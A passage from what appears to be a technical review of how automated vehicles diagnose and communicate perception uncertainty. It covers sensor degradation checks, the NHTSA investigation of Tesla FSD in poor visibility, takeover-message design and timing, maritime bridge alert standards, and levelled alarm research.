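| Dirty or dazzled sensor | A blurred patch stays in the same place while the scene moves, or many pixels are at full brightness | Driver: watch the road directly and take over. Remote operator: use another camera, keep the vehicle slow or stopped, and send for cleaning |
| Rain or fog | Contrast fades quickly with distance, and the lidar picks up droplets close to the vehicle | Slow to a speed that suits the visible distance |
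| Object too distant | The object covers fewer pixels or laser points than the detector needs | Watch the spot and slow down to gain time |
| Object partly hidden | Something nearer lies on the same line of sight, and the visible part is too small for the distance | Watch the edge of whatever blocks the view and be ready to brake |
| Unfamiliar object | The image is large and clear, but the network's description of it is unlike any training example | Decide what it is and whether the vehicle can pass |
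| Unclear class | Two classes have similar scores, or the label keeps changing while the position is steady | Assume the more vulnerable class until the object is identifiable |
| Sensors in disagreement | One sensor reports an object where another has a clear view, is within range and reports nothing | Check the marked spot by eye and keep the speed low |
| Map or position error | Kerbs, rails and signs are all shifted in the same direction from their mapped positions | Confirm the lane or track before accepting the planned route |

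Disagreement between sensors is often caused by something else in the table, such as dirt on a camera. The system should report the disagreement as the cause of the alarm only when it finds no other cause.

*Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (Europe's Rail, 2023) gives a similar but shorter classification for trains. It separates outside influences, such as fog or a drop of water on the sensor, from internal failures, such as a lost connection. In either case the train has to measure how much it can still detect. If necessary, it sends an alarm with detailed diagnostic information to the fleet management system, so that staff can clean or replace the part. Walls, tunnels and trains on the next track also block the view, but Europe's Rail regards this as normal operation. The train calculates those blind areas from its map, its position and any train alongside.

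The use case requires these measurements but does not give a method for them. Its diagnostic alarm is also meant for maintenance staff. A technician can act on the message "camera 2 contaminated", but a remote driver needs to know which part of the track is out of view.

### Checking the sensor before the object

Diagnosis should start by checking for anything that degrades the whole image, because it distorts the later tests. A smeared lens can make an ordinary pedestrian look unlike anything in the training data, and the system would then report an unfamiliar object.

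The first sensor check is whether images and laser scans arrive complete and on time. A program then looks for dirt by comparing many frames. The road moves through the image as the vehicle drives, but a smear stays in the same place, so a patch that remains blurred for several seconds is probably on the lens. The program checks for glare by counting the pixels at full brightness. The vehicle can then try to remove the cause by wiping the lens or shortening the exposure. If the confidence score recovers, the diagnosis is confirmed and the operator may not need to do anything. But wiping takes time, so the vehicle should raise the alarm without waiting for it when an obstacle may be close.

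The next measurement is visibility. In fog, the contrast of a dark object against the sky at the horizon falls with distance d:

C = C₀ · e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast at close range and β describes how thick the fog is. Suppose roadside posts of the same kind have a contrast of 0.60 at 20 metres and 0.30 at 80 metres. Contrast halves over 60 metres, so β = ln 2 / 60 ≈ 0.0116. Visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, is about 3/β, or 260 metres. The method needs suitable objects whose distances are known from a lidar or a map. At night, or where there is no sky behind the posts, the program has to rely on other evidence, such as the greatest distance at which the lidar still gets returns from signs.

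If the sensors and the air are clear, the system next checks the object itself. It calculates how many pixels and laser points an object of that type should produce at the measured distance. If even an object in full view would produce too few for reliable recognition, distance is a cause. If the object produces far fewer than expected and something stands in front of it, part of it is probably hidden. The class scores and label history show whether the detector's output is split between two classes, and a comparison with fixed landmarks reveals position errors. In the Dutch signal trial, the first uncertainty was which track a signal belonged to, so an alarm there should have prompted the remote driver to identify the track before the colour.

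Location can also help identify the cause. Rahman and colleagues describe a system by Gurau and colleagues that used a robot's earlier visits to a location to predict how well it would detect pedestrians there, and allowed or refused autonomous driving accordingly. This approach should suit trains because they run over the same line every day. If detection has failed at a bend before, the diagnosis can start by checking for the same cause, although the record alone does not explain the new failure.

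The last step is to compare the network's response with its responses to the training data. One method in the survey, by Cheng and colleagues, stores which neurons were active for each training image and counts how many differ in the current pattern. If the closest stored pattern differs in 3 of 40 neurons, the object resembles something the network has learned. A difference of 14 would suggest that it does not, provided the designer has checked what differences are normal. Henzinger and colleagues instead store a simplified form of all the values a layer produced during training and check whether the new values fall outside it. Neither comparison proves that an object is familiar, because a network can respond to a new object with the same pattern as to a familiar one.

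### A person at 80 metres

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 50 km/h in daylight when its camera detector outputs "pedestrian, 0.45" for something on the right, 80 metres ahead. The lidar returns three points from the same direction.

The count of only three lidar points is mainly a result of distance and does not mean that the lidar contradicts the camera. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, they are 0.28 and 0.56 metres apart at 80 metres. An adult half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall, in full view, would then produce about five points at that distance and about 87 at 20 metres.

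The camera has a focal length equivalent to 1,600 pixels, so a 1.7-metre adult at 80 metres should be 1,600 × 1.7 / 80 = 34 pixels tall in the image, but the detector's box is only 17 pixels tall.

| Possible cause | What the checks find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty or dazzled sensor | No patch stays blurred, and 0.1% of pixels are at full brightness | Excluded |
| Rain or fog | Contrast falls from 0.60 at 20 m to 0.57 at 80 m, so visibility is about 3.5 km | Excluded |
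| Too distant | Adults in full view at 80 m score 0.75 on average in the detector's test recordings | Contributes, but does not explain 0.45 |
| Partly hidden | Half the expected height is visible, and the laser beam that should reach the legs hits a parked car at 76 m | Supported |
| Unfamiliar object | The closest training examples are pedestrians, but 17 pixels give little to compare | Not excluded |
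| Unclear class | The next class, cyclist, scores 0.06, and the label has not changed in ten frames | Excluded |
| Sensors in disagreement | All three laser points fall inside the camera's box | Excluded |
| Map or position error | Kerbs and signs are within 0.1 m of their mapped positions | Excluded |

The most likely explanation is an adult whose lower half is behind the parked car. A small child in full view would also be about 17 pixels tall, but the laser points lie 1.0 and 1.5 metres above the road, which rules this out. A coat on a fence is still possible, but the driver should watch the same spot either way.

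Diagnosing the cause must not delay the response. If the driver needs five seconds to react and the car brakes at 7 m/s², the car travels 69 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking. The total of 83 metres is three more than are available, so the car has to start slowing before the driver acts. The sensor and visibility checks can run continuously so their results are ready when a doubtful object appears. The system can also add the cause to an alarm that has already started.

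### Explanations written by software

The procedure above works only for causes the designer has thought of and found a way to measure. Other methods generate an explanation from the image or the network, but the explanation can look convincing without being faithful, that is, without describing what changed the detector's output.

A heat map colours the parts of the image that most influenced the detector's output. One way to check the map is to cover the marked area and run the detector again. If the score drops from 0.45 to 0.10, but only to 0.43 when an unmarked area of the same size is covered, the detector was using something in the marked area. Another way is to replace the network's learned values with random ones, which should change the map completely. If the map still traces the outline of the person, it reflects the edges in the picture rather than what the network learned.

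Even a heat map that passes both tests shows only which parts of the image the detector used. In the invented case, the map would probably highlight the person's head and shoulders, and it would highlight much the same area if the person were standing in full view in fog. The map could therefore help the driver find the person but could not identify the cause of the alarm.

A program trained on a system's past errors may be more useful for directing attention than a heat map of a successful detection, because it shows where the system tends to fail. Rabiee and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, trained such a program to mark the patches of an image in which an obstacle-avoidance system misses obstacles or reports false ones. They used indoor and outdoor recordings to show that this was feasible.

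Testing altered images gives better evidence of a cause. The program edits one feature of the image, for example by removing haze or reducing glare, and runs the detector again. If the score rises from 0.45 to 0.80 without the haze, then haze probably matters. The test does show that the detector responded to the edit, but an edit rarely changes only one thing. Removing haze also sharpens edges, which could raise a distant pedestrian's score even on a clear day. Software that fills in a person's hidden legs adds the evidence the detector was missing, and it might do the same for a coat on a fence. Running the detector again on each altered image also adds to the delay.

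A vision-language model, which is trained on pictures and text together, can describe the scene in a sentence such as "A pedestrian is partly hidden by a parked car, and the sun is low." Unless the model also receives data from the detector, its description depends on the image alone. The description would be the same if the detector had worked perfectly, or if the real fault were a delayed laser scan. The model can easily mention a low sun because it is visible in the image, but a position error is not.

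It is safer to give the model the measurement results and have it only put them into words. Engineers can test this by changing one result, for example visibility from 3.5 kilometres to 100 metres, and checking that the sentence changes to match. If the sentence still gives the low sun as the cause, the wording does not follow the diagnosis.

### When to leave the cause open

An alarm that gives the wrong cause can be worse than one that gives no cause. If the alarm in the invented case gives the low sun as the cause, the driver may reach for the visor and look towards the brightest part of the road while the person steps out from behind the parked car on the right. A remote operator who reads "camera dirty" may start checking the other cameras and calling for a technician. Either explanation is easy to believe because the sun really is low or the lens really has a spot on it.

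Suppose that naming the right cause saves the operator a time s, and naming a wrong one costs a time w. If the named cause is right with probability q, naming it saves time on average when

q > w / (s + w)

If a correct cause saves the operator half a second and a wrong one loses one and a half, the cause should be right at least 75% of the time to avoid losing time on average. The average is not enough when time is short, because an operator with only one second to spare would respond too late after a wrong cause, however rarely that happens.

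The value of q depends on how common each cause is. Engineers can estimate it by adding known faults to clear recordings and counting how often the system names them correctly. For example, a system might recognise 80 of 100 fog scenes and mistake the other 20 for glare, and recognise 70 of 100 glare scenes and mistake the other 30 for fog. If fog and glare are equally common, a diagnosis of glare is right 78% of the time. On a route where fog is nine times as common as glare, a diagnosis of fog is right 96% of the time but a diagnosis of glare only 28%, so the system could name fog there but should not name glare.

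If the remaining causes call for the same action, the alarm can give the action and the location without choosing one cause. The alarm should describe the cause as unknown when they call for different actions, or when the system could not run the tests that would tell them apart. It can still report what the system has measured, such as an object on the right at 80 metres. Europe's Rail applies a similar principle to wheel grip. A train that cannot estimate how slippery the rails are reports this to its other systems so that they can switch to a fallback.

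### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

All of this assumes that the system detects when its view has deteriorated. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software does so. FSD controls the car but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, traces the investigation to four crashes, including one in which a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian.

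Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras. The company began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a program to detect degraded camera performance. Without a second type of sensor, the software has to tell from the camera image alone whether that image is degraded. If glare hides a car ahead, the image may look much like one of an empty road.

By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

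Tesla started work on an update to the detection program on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has claimed that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation on 18 March 2026, it did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it.

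These findings do not show how often FSD warns drivers in time, because NHTSA collected data on crashes and not on successful warnings. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported because of gaps Tesla described in its data and labelling.

NHTSA has since written to Tesla to ask for the missing figures (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2 July 2026). The request covers conditions that a car cannot clear by itself, which excludes rain that the wipers can remove. NHTSA wants to know how long the software takes to recognise such a condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. It also asks which conditions the software cannot recognise, what confidence value triggers each alert, and how many correct and false detections the software makes.

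In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has also asked why, and has requested any tests of the effect on drivers. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the software's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks whether public statements are accurate, such as Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers who believe it little reason to watch for fog.

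The investigation is now an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, includes a timeline in which the March upgrade is still the latest step in the visibility investigation.

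## Writing the alarm message

Once a system has identified the likely cause of its uncertainty, the designer must decide whether the alarm message should tell the operator. Under the rule for naming a cause, the message should include it only if naming it saves time or helps in some other way. Naming the cause could lead to a better response, such as looking and braking where the danger is. It could also improve the operator's understanding of the system, which helps at later alarms. It might raise trust too, but that is a benefit only if the operator trusted the system too little.

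### Speed

There is little evidence that spoken explanations help drivers respond faster. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Politis and colleagues and by Forster and colleagues that compared a beep with a beep followed by speech. Drivers preferred the combination but did not respond significantly faster.

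Naming the required action saves a little time. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) showed 45 people videos of a self-driving car on an empty four-lane road. A cue appeared for three quarters of a second, then a sign with a new lane or speed, and participants pressed one of two buttons to make the change. Half of the cues indicated whether to expect a lane or speed change, and the other half were neutral. Responses took an average of 585 milliseconds after an informative cue and 628 after a neutral one, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Error rates hardly differed.

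In half of the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. This interruption simulated a phone call arriving just after the alarm. It reduced the benefit of the informative cue from 50 milliseconds to 37. Berger and colleagues recommend muting calls and music when a takeover request starts.

At 100 km/h, a car travels 1.2 metres in the 43 milliseconds saved. The participants sat with their fingers on the buttons and expected a task in every trial, so the result may not apply to a driver who is reading. The cue named the task but not the reason for it, so the result does not show that naming fog or glare would help.

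Pointing out the hazard itself may be more useful. In an experiment by Borojeni and colleagues, also reviewed by Matsuo and colleagues, a strip of lights signalled the takeover request and drew drivers' attention to hazards such as roadblocks. The drivers checked their surroundings, reacted sooner and had more time left before they would have reached the obstacle.

### Better responses

In another experiment from the same review, Wright and colleagues compared three spoken messages: "take over control", "crosswalk ahead" and "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". Drivers who heard "crosswalk ahead" were the most likely to avoid a crash, and adding the instruction to scan for pedestrians did not help.

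Fu, Zou and Tan (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness*, compared takeover requests with no explanation, a reason ("why"), an outcome ("what"), or both. Giving both improved drivers' situational awareness and takeovers the most. Men benefited more than women from the reason alone. The results favour stating a cause only when the message also includes what is happening.

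Matsuo and colleagues tested spoken messages giving the cause of a takeover request on 45 drivers aged 22 to 28, in three groups of 15. Their simulated Level 3 car could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or fog with visibility below 40 metres, and it requested a takeover ten seconds before reaching either limit. Many scenes combined a sharp curve with thin fog, or thick fog with a gentle curve, so a driver could easily mistake which condition had caused the request.

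One group heard only "Take over!", spoken twice in two seconds. The other two groups also heard the trigger, as in "Thick fog, take over!", spoken twice in four seconds. One of these two groups received a further explanation after each takeover. It began five seconds after the driver switched the automation back on, lasted ten seconds, and gave the exact limit of 230 or 40 metres.

On the last of 14 drives, the car approached a sharp curve and the alarm failed. The automation switched off at the limit, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

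| Result | "Take over!" only | With trigger | With trigger and later reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on a test of the car's limits | 9 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Drivers who took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Drivers who collided | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Test scores were about one standard deviation higher when the message included the trigger (Hedges' g = 1.06), and about another standard deviation higher when it also included the later reason (g = 1.01). When the alarm failed, drivers who had heard the reasons took over much earlier than those who had heard only "Take over!" (g = 1.38). Hearing the trigger alone made no clear difference (g = 0.35).

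The separate benefit of the later reason is less certain. Drivers who heard it took over earlier than those who heard only the trigger (0.74), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The difference in collisions, one against six, could also be due to chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.08, own calculation).

The experiment also made the lesson unusually easy to apply. Road signs in the simulator showed the radius of each curve, so drivers who remembered the 230-metre limit could compare it with the sign, whereas no road sign shows when a detector is likely to miss a half-hidden cyclist. The drivers had no book or film to distract them, and Matsuo and colleagues measured takeover times only on the drive without an alarm. Their results therefore show that explanations can prepare drivers for an alarm that fails, but they do not show that hearing the cause improves the response to a working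 alarm.

### Understanding and trust

People may wrongly feel that they understand a system. In a Munich simulator study by Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018), 20 of 40 drivers heard an explanation 14 seconds after each of three takeover requests. They felt more strongly than the other 20 that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. As Matsuo and colleagues point out, the study did not check whether the drivers' understanding was correct.

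The explanations in Munich did not raise trust. After a takeover caused by roadworks, trust fell among the drivers who had heard the explanation, while it stayed the same in the other group. In the DEKRA track test, the message "sensor malfunction" made no significant difference to trust either.

Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, found the opposite. They exposed 46 people to situations in which a simulated car blocked the driver's input or took control away, then showed them one of three text messages. Messages that explained why the car had acted led to better understanding, more trust and more appropriate reliance than messages about how control was now divided. The driving situation affected people's opinions of the car's behaviour more than the text did.

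The type of event may explain the disagreement. A takeover request reveals something the car cannot do, so a driver who understands the reason may sensibly trust the car less. When a car intervenes to protect the driver, an explanation shows that the car detected a danger. Designers should therefore not judge a takeover message by whether it raises trust.

An explanation can also expose the system's mistakes. In *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), 39 people took three virtual drives of about four minutes each in a driverless car. A voice announced nearby road users and gave reasons for the car's actions. On one drive it used vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any recognition errors. On the other two it used specific terms, and there were errors in 1 of 22 announcements on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. These errors, such as calling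 a car a van, never affected the driving.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Anxiety | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Wish to take over | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the drive with frequent errors than on either of the other two. Their wish to take over was significantly stronger on that drive only when compared with the drive with vague announcements. Vague announcements did not make passengers feel safer than specific ones that were nearly always right.

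These passengers could not take control, so their anxiety served no purpose. An operator, by contrast, has good reason to watch more closely after hearing a pedestrian described as a cyclist. But if the detector cannot determine the class and the response is the same either way, "person" is a better word than "cyclist", and "object" may be better than both.

### Before, during or after the alarm

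The same explanation can prepare a driver who hears it early and distract one who hears it during the takeover. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, tested this with 23 drivers who were playing a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards roadworks. A beep 15 seconds before the roadworks told them to take over. Each driver experienced four versions:

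| Version | Average rank (1 = best) | Time pressure, on a 20-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.6 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.5 |
| Notice 15 seconds before the beep | 1.87 | 2.5 |
| Notice and explanation 15 seconds before the beep | 1.70 | 5.4 |

Thirteen of the 23 drivers ranked the early notice with an explanation first, and nobody chose the beep alone. The drivers' rankings agreed moderately (Kendall's W = 0.48, where 1 means complete agreement). The advantage came from the early notice. Adding the explanation did not significantly change the ranking, and the average time pressure more than doubled. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. Wiehr and colleagues report no takeover times, so the results describe drivers' preferences.

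Two drivers found the version with an explanation after the beep the most complicated. One understood the beep but forgot to take over because the explanation was distracting. The wording may have contributed. In one message, the instruction to take over came only after a description of a red car's three lane changes and speculation that its driver was ill or drunk. Spoken at about 150 words a minute, the English version lasts 14 seconds, nearly the whole time available, and the instruction begins after almost ten seconds.

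A spoken explanation can change where a driver looks, although listening does not require the eyes. Wiehr and colleagues suggest that drivers may try to check it after hearing it. A driver told about a red car will probably search for it, even if a closer vehicle is now the greater danger.

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, review similar research in which people under time pressure trusted a system more when it gave its reasoning as well as its plan and the expected outcome. However, they also understood the situation less well and performed worse. Matsuo and colleagues avoided most of this problem by naming the trigger in two words and giving the full reason only after the car was driving itself again.

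In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues note that explanations before an action improve trust and understanding, but that the right timing is unclear when the driver's workload varies. One option is to let the driver ask for the explanation. In an experiment with 30 drivers, Taylor, Wang and Jeon compared a voice that gave "what" and "why" together with one that gave the "why" only on request. Drivers found the on-request voice more natural and felt that it responded faster. Explaining on request suits a message with half a minute to spare, but a driver with a few seconds left should not have to ask for anything essential.

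### Action, location, cause, time left

A message for an uncertain obstacle can have up to four parts, in this order: the action required, the location of the danger, the cause of the doubt and the time left. None of these experiments compared orders, so this order is based on reasoning. A driver may act or stop listening before the message ends, so the parts that matter least to the immediate response should come last. Matsuo and colleagues put the cause first, which delayed "take over" by about a second. A distinctive tone that always means "take over" would reduce this delay.

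The action should be as specific as the system can safely make it. "Brake" is quicker to follow than "take over", but it is the wrong instruction if the driver needs to steer. The location should refer to something the driver can see, such as "right, behind the parked van", rather than an angle or a track number. Here the location also gives the cause, so the message needs no separate explanation of occlusion.

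The message should state the cause briefly and name something the driver can confirm with a glance at the road, such as "fog" rather than "low detection confidence."

Each part suits a different channel:

| Part | Channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting attention | Tone and vibration in the seat | Both reach a driver who is looking elsewhere |
| Action | Speech of one to five words | The driver can keep looking at the road |
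| Location | Light or marker on the windscreen, on the side of the danger | It directs the eyes to the road instead of the dashboard |
| Cause | Speech if there is time, with text that stays on the display | Vibration cannot explain a cause, and speech is gone once the driver has missed it |
| Time left | Shrinking bar and more frequent tones | A spoken number is out of date within a second |

The research that Matsuo and colleagues review supports several of these choices. In a simulator study by Petermeijer and colleagues with 101 participants, drivers reacted faster to sounds and vibrations than to visual takeover requests. Gonçalves and colleagues found that coloured ambient light in the car helped drivers focus on the road. A steering wheel that changed shape under the driver's palms to suggest a direction reassured drivers about a decision they had already made, but did not help them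 make it.

For a remote operator, the highlighted live image that Hyde and colleagues ask for already shows the location.

### Messages for 2, 8 and 30 seconds

The time available determines how many of the four parts fit into a message. The examples below assume speech at 2.5 words per second.

| Lead time | Situation | Spoken message | Other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | A person steps into the road 28 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h | "Brake!" | Loud tone, strong vibration, and a light on the side of the danger |
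| 8 s | A person stands half hidden by a van 110 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h | "Take over. Person on the right, behind the parked van." | Tone and vibration at the start, a marker on the windscreen and a shrinking bar |
| 30 s | A fog bank lies 800 metres ahead of a car at 100 km/h | "Get ready to take over. Fog in eight hundred metres. Too thick for the cameras. Twenty seconds left." | Soft tone at the start, text and countdown on the display, and a second tone with "Take over now" ten seconds before the fog |

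With two seconds of lead time, a driver braking at 7 m/s² has to start within about one second to stop in time, so the car must brake by itself. The word "Brake!" takes less than half a second to say and may help a driver who is already watching. The signals start together because a tone played first would use up part of the remaining second. Explaining the cause would only compete with the road for the driver's attention, so the explanation should wait until the car is safe and driving itself again, as it did in Matsuo and colleagues' work.

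The message for the eight-second alarm starts with a half-second tone and ends after 4.5 seconds. A driver who acts on the first two words can begin after 1.3 seconds, and one who listens to the end still has about 2.5 seconds before braking must start. The car can slow down during the message to widen this margin. The message omits the remaining time because speaking it would take about another second and the shrinking bar already shows it.

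The message played with 30 seconds left contains all four parts and takes less than eight seconds. It gives the time left as 20 seconds because about 22 will remain when the message ends, and rounding down is safer than rounding up. The driver can finish a sentence or put down a cup before the second tone. The car can explain more about the fog or the cameras if the driver asks.

This message is longer than some in current research. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* allowed drivers to sleep in a simulator. A voice then asked them to take over promptly and told them that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone followed every five seconds and sounded continuously for the last five seconds. The voice message gave no location or cause, which seems reasonable for a driver who first has to wake up and sit upright.

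### Alerts on a ship's bridge

Ships' officers also receive alerts from many machines at once. The *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, defines four priorities according to how soon someone has to respond. The last column of this table applies these priorities to an automated car.

| Priority | Meaning on a ship | Possible equivalent in a car |
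|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or to the ship, requiring immediate action | The 2-second message |
| Alarm | A condition that needs immediate attention and action to keep the ship safe | The 8-second message |
| Warning | No immediate hazard, but one may develop if nobody acts | The 30-second message |
| Caution | The lowest priority, with no need for an instant response | One dirty camera whose view the other sensors cover |

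An alarm's priority depends on the consequence of the fault as well as the fault itself. In an integrated navigation system, the loss of one of three position sensors may warrant only a caution, because the ship still has a reliable position. A designer of automated cars can treat a blocked camera the same way, provided the remaining sensors cover its view.

IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) covers how alerts are handled across the whole bridge and sorts them by the information an officer needs. A manual from the equipment maker JRC describes the categories. For a category A alert, such as danger of collision, the officer has to consult the equipment that raised it, for example the radar display. For a category B alert, the text on the central alert screen gives enough information. The crew cannot acknowledge category C alerts on the bridge.

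An alarm about an uncertain obstacle resembles category A, because text cannot replace looking at the road or the video. A control centre should therefore not let a remote operator dismiss the alarm from a message list without opening the video. The message "Camera 2 dirty, book a cleaning" resembles category B, and a technician can act on the text alone.

IMO's rules for integrated navigation systems also require a central display that helps the bridge team identify an abnormal situation, its source and its reason, and supports their decision. A ship's officer often has minutes to read such a display, so the requirement supports giving detailed causes in the 30-second message but not in the 2-second one.

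Grouping alerts by cause matters as much as stating the cause. The Nautical Institute's *Clearing the confusion* gives the example of a ship whose satellite navigation is jammed. Many devices on the bridge depend on the signal for position or time, so they all raise alarms, and the crew may have to acknowledge each one differently. Fog could similarly trigger several alarms in a car by degrading three cameras and a lidar at once. The driver should then receive a single message about the fog instead of four separate sensor alerts.

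This only works if all the equipment follows the same scheme. According to the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Bridge alert management*, manufacturers may add their own alerts but must use IMO's definitions, and the bridge standard overrides conflicting requirements for individual devices. A car needs a similar order of precedence if its factory collision warning and its automated driving system can both sound an alarm.

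Some users of the bridge rules are dissatisfied with them. The International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA, 2026) reports that an IMO sub-committee working on engine-room alarms rejected the bridge approach and concluded that a better one was needed. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*, on the January 2026 meeting, reports a narrower objection from a marine engineers' institute, that a shared standard would suit neither bridge teams nor engineers because they do different work. By the same argument, a driver and a maintenance technician should receive different messages about a dirty camera.

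## Showing how certain the machine is

With a takeover request, the operator learns that the system is uncertain only when the estimated danger crosses a threshold. Designers can also show the operator this estimate earlier, either in steps or continuously.

In an invented case, a car is approaching a person half hidden by a van. The estimated probability that a human will have to act rises as the car gets closer:

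| Design | 10 s away (2%) | 7 s away (10%) | 4 s away (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off alarm, threshold 30% | Silent | Silent | Alarm |
| Levelled alarm, thresholds 8% and 30% | Silent | Warning | Alarm |
| Continuous display with an alarm at 30% | Low reading | Medium reading | High reading and alarm |

Unlike a ship's alert priorities, these levels do not indicate urgency: a fog bank 800 metres ahead can be certain without being urgent.

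### Alarms with several levels

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed levelled alarms in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while checking four numbers for signs of a "signal", and a simulated monitor showed how likely a signal was. This information helped them divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their load. Only four people took part, so later experiments carry more weight. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* that people may respond to fewer alarms when they know the likelihood, but pick out the true ones better, especially when they are busy.

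Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. Participants with a levelled alarm trusted it more and did better at both tasks than those with an on-off alarm.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that participants responded to about 70% of the alerts from an on-off alarm that was right 43% of the time. The levelled system raised just as many alerts but split them into alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and warnings, which were right 29% of the time. Participants responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings.

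A second experiment, with 44 students, added a third level. Each system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, about 29 of them for real faults. The last two columns are estimates that assume participants chose at random among alerts of the same level, since they had no other information to guide them.

| System | Responses (share of alerts justified) | Unnecessary repairs | Real faults ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
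| On-off | 38 of 68 alarms (43%) | 22 | 13 |
| Two levels | 16 of 16 alarms (88%), 12 of 52 warnings (29%) | 10 | 12 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 alarms (88%), 12 of 18 strong warnings (50%), 1 of 34 weak warnings (18%) | 9 | 9 |

Both levelled systems significantly reduced unnecessary repairs, but neither significantly reduced the number of faults that participants ignored, which matters far more for an obstacle alarm.

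The scoring partly explains why people ignored so many warnings. Both kinds of error lost two points, so by the rule for setting alarm thresholds, a repair was worthwhile only if the chance of a fault exceeded 50%, and people were right to ignore a 29% warning. On the road, where missing a pedestrian is far worse than glancing up needlessly, a 29% warning would deserve an immediate response, but a driver who has learned that amber warnings are usually false alarms may not respond.

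The third level may also have added less than it seems. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that participants treated the weak warnings like a green light and the strong ones like an alarm. If so, they were using the system as an on-off alarm, and a real on-off alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

A middle level is most useful when it is paired with an easy action of its own, such as a look at the road. In the 2014 experiment, some participants could check a container's raw data before deciding. Checking improved their decisions with both kinds of alarm, but it took time away from the ordering task only in the on-off group. Combining levels with checking gave the best results. This advantage depends on how easy it is to check. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, made checking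 more demanding and found no benefit from levels over an on-off alarm. A driver can check a warning by glancing through the windscreen, while a remote operator may have to leave one vehicle's video to open another's.

If the operator cannot check anything, or waits to see whether amber turns red, the middle level only postpones the decision. In the invented case, a driver who looks up at the warning has seven seconds, while one who waits for the alarm has four. The average driver in dense traffic would take most of those four seconds to make a first input. An on-off alarm with its threshold at 8% would have gone off with seven seconds left, but it would also produce more false alarms. So the warning should tell the operator what to do, such as "Check right", and the designer should count lead time from the level at which operators actually respond.

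### Continuous displays and where drivers look

A continuous display lets the operator check how certain the machine is before any alarm threshold is reached, but it competes with the road for attention. An early uncertainty display, by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), used a stylised face and gestures to indicate that an automated car was uncertain. It had only two states, certain and uncertain, so it was closer to an alarm than to a continuous display. Alexander Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, reports that it improved takeovers and raised trust.

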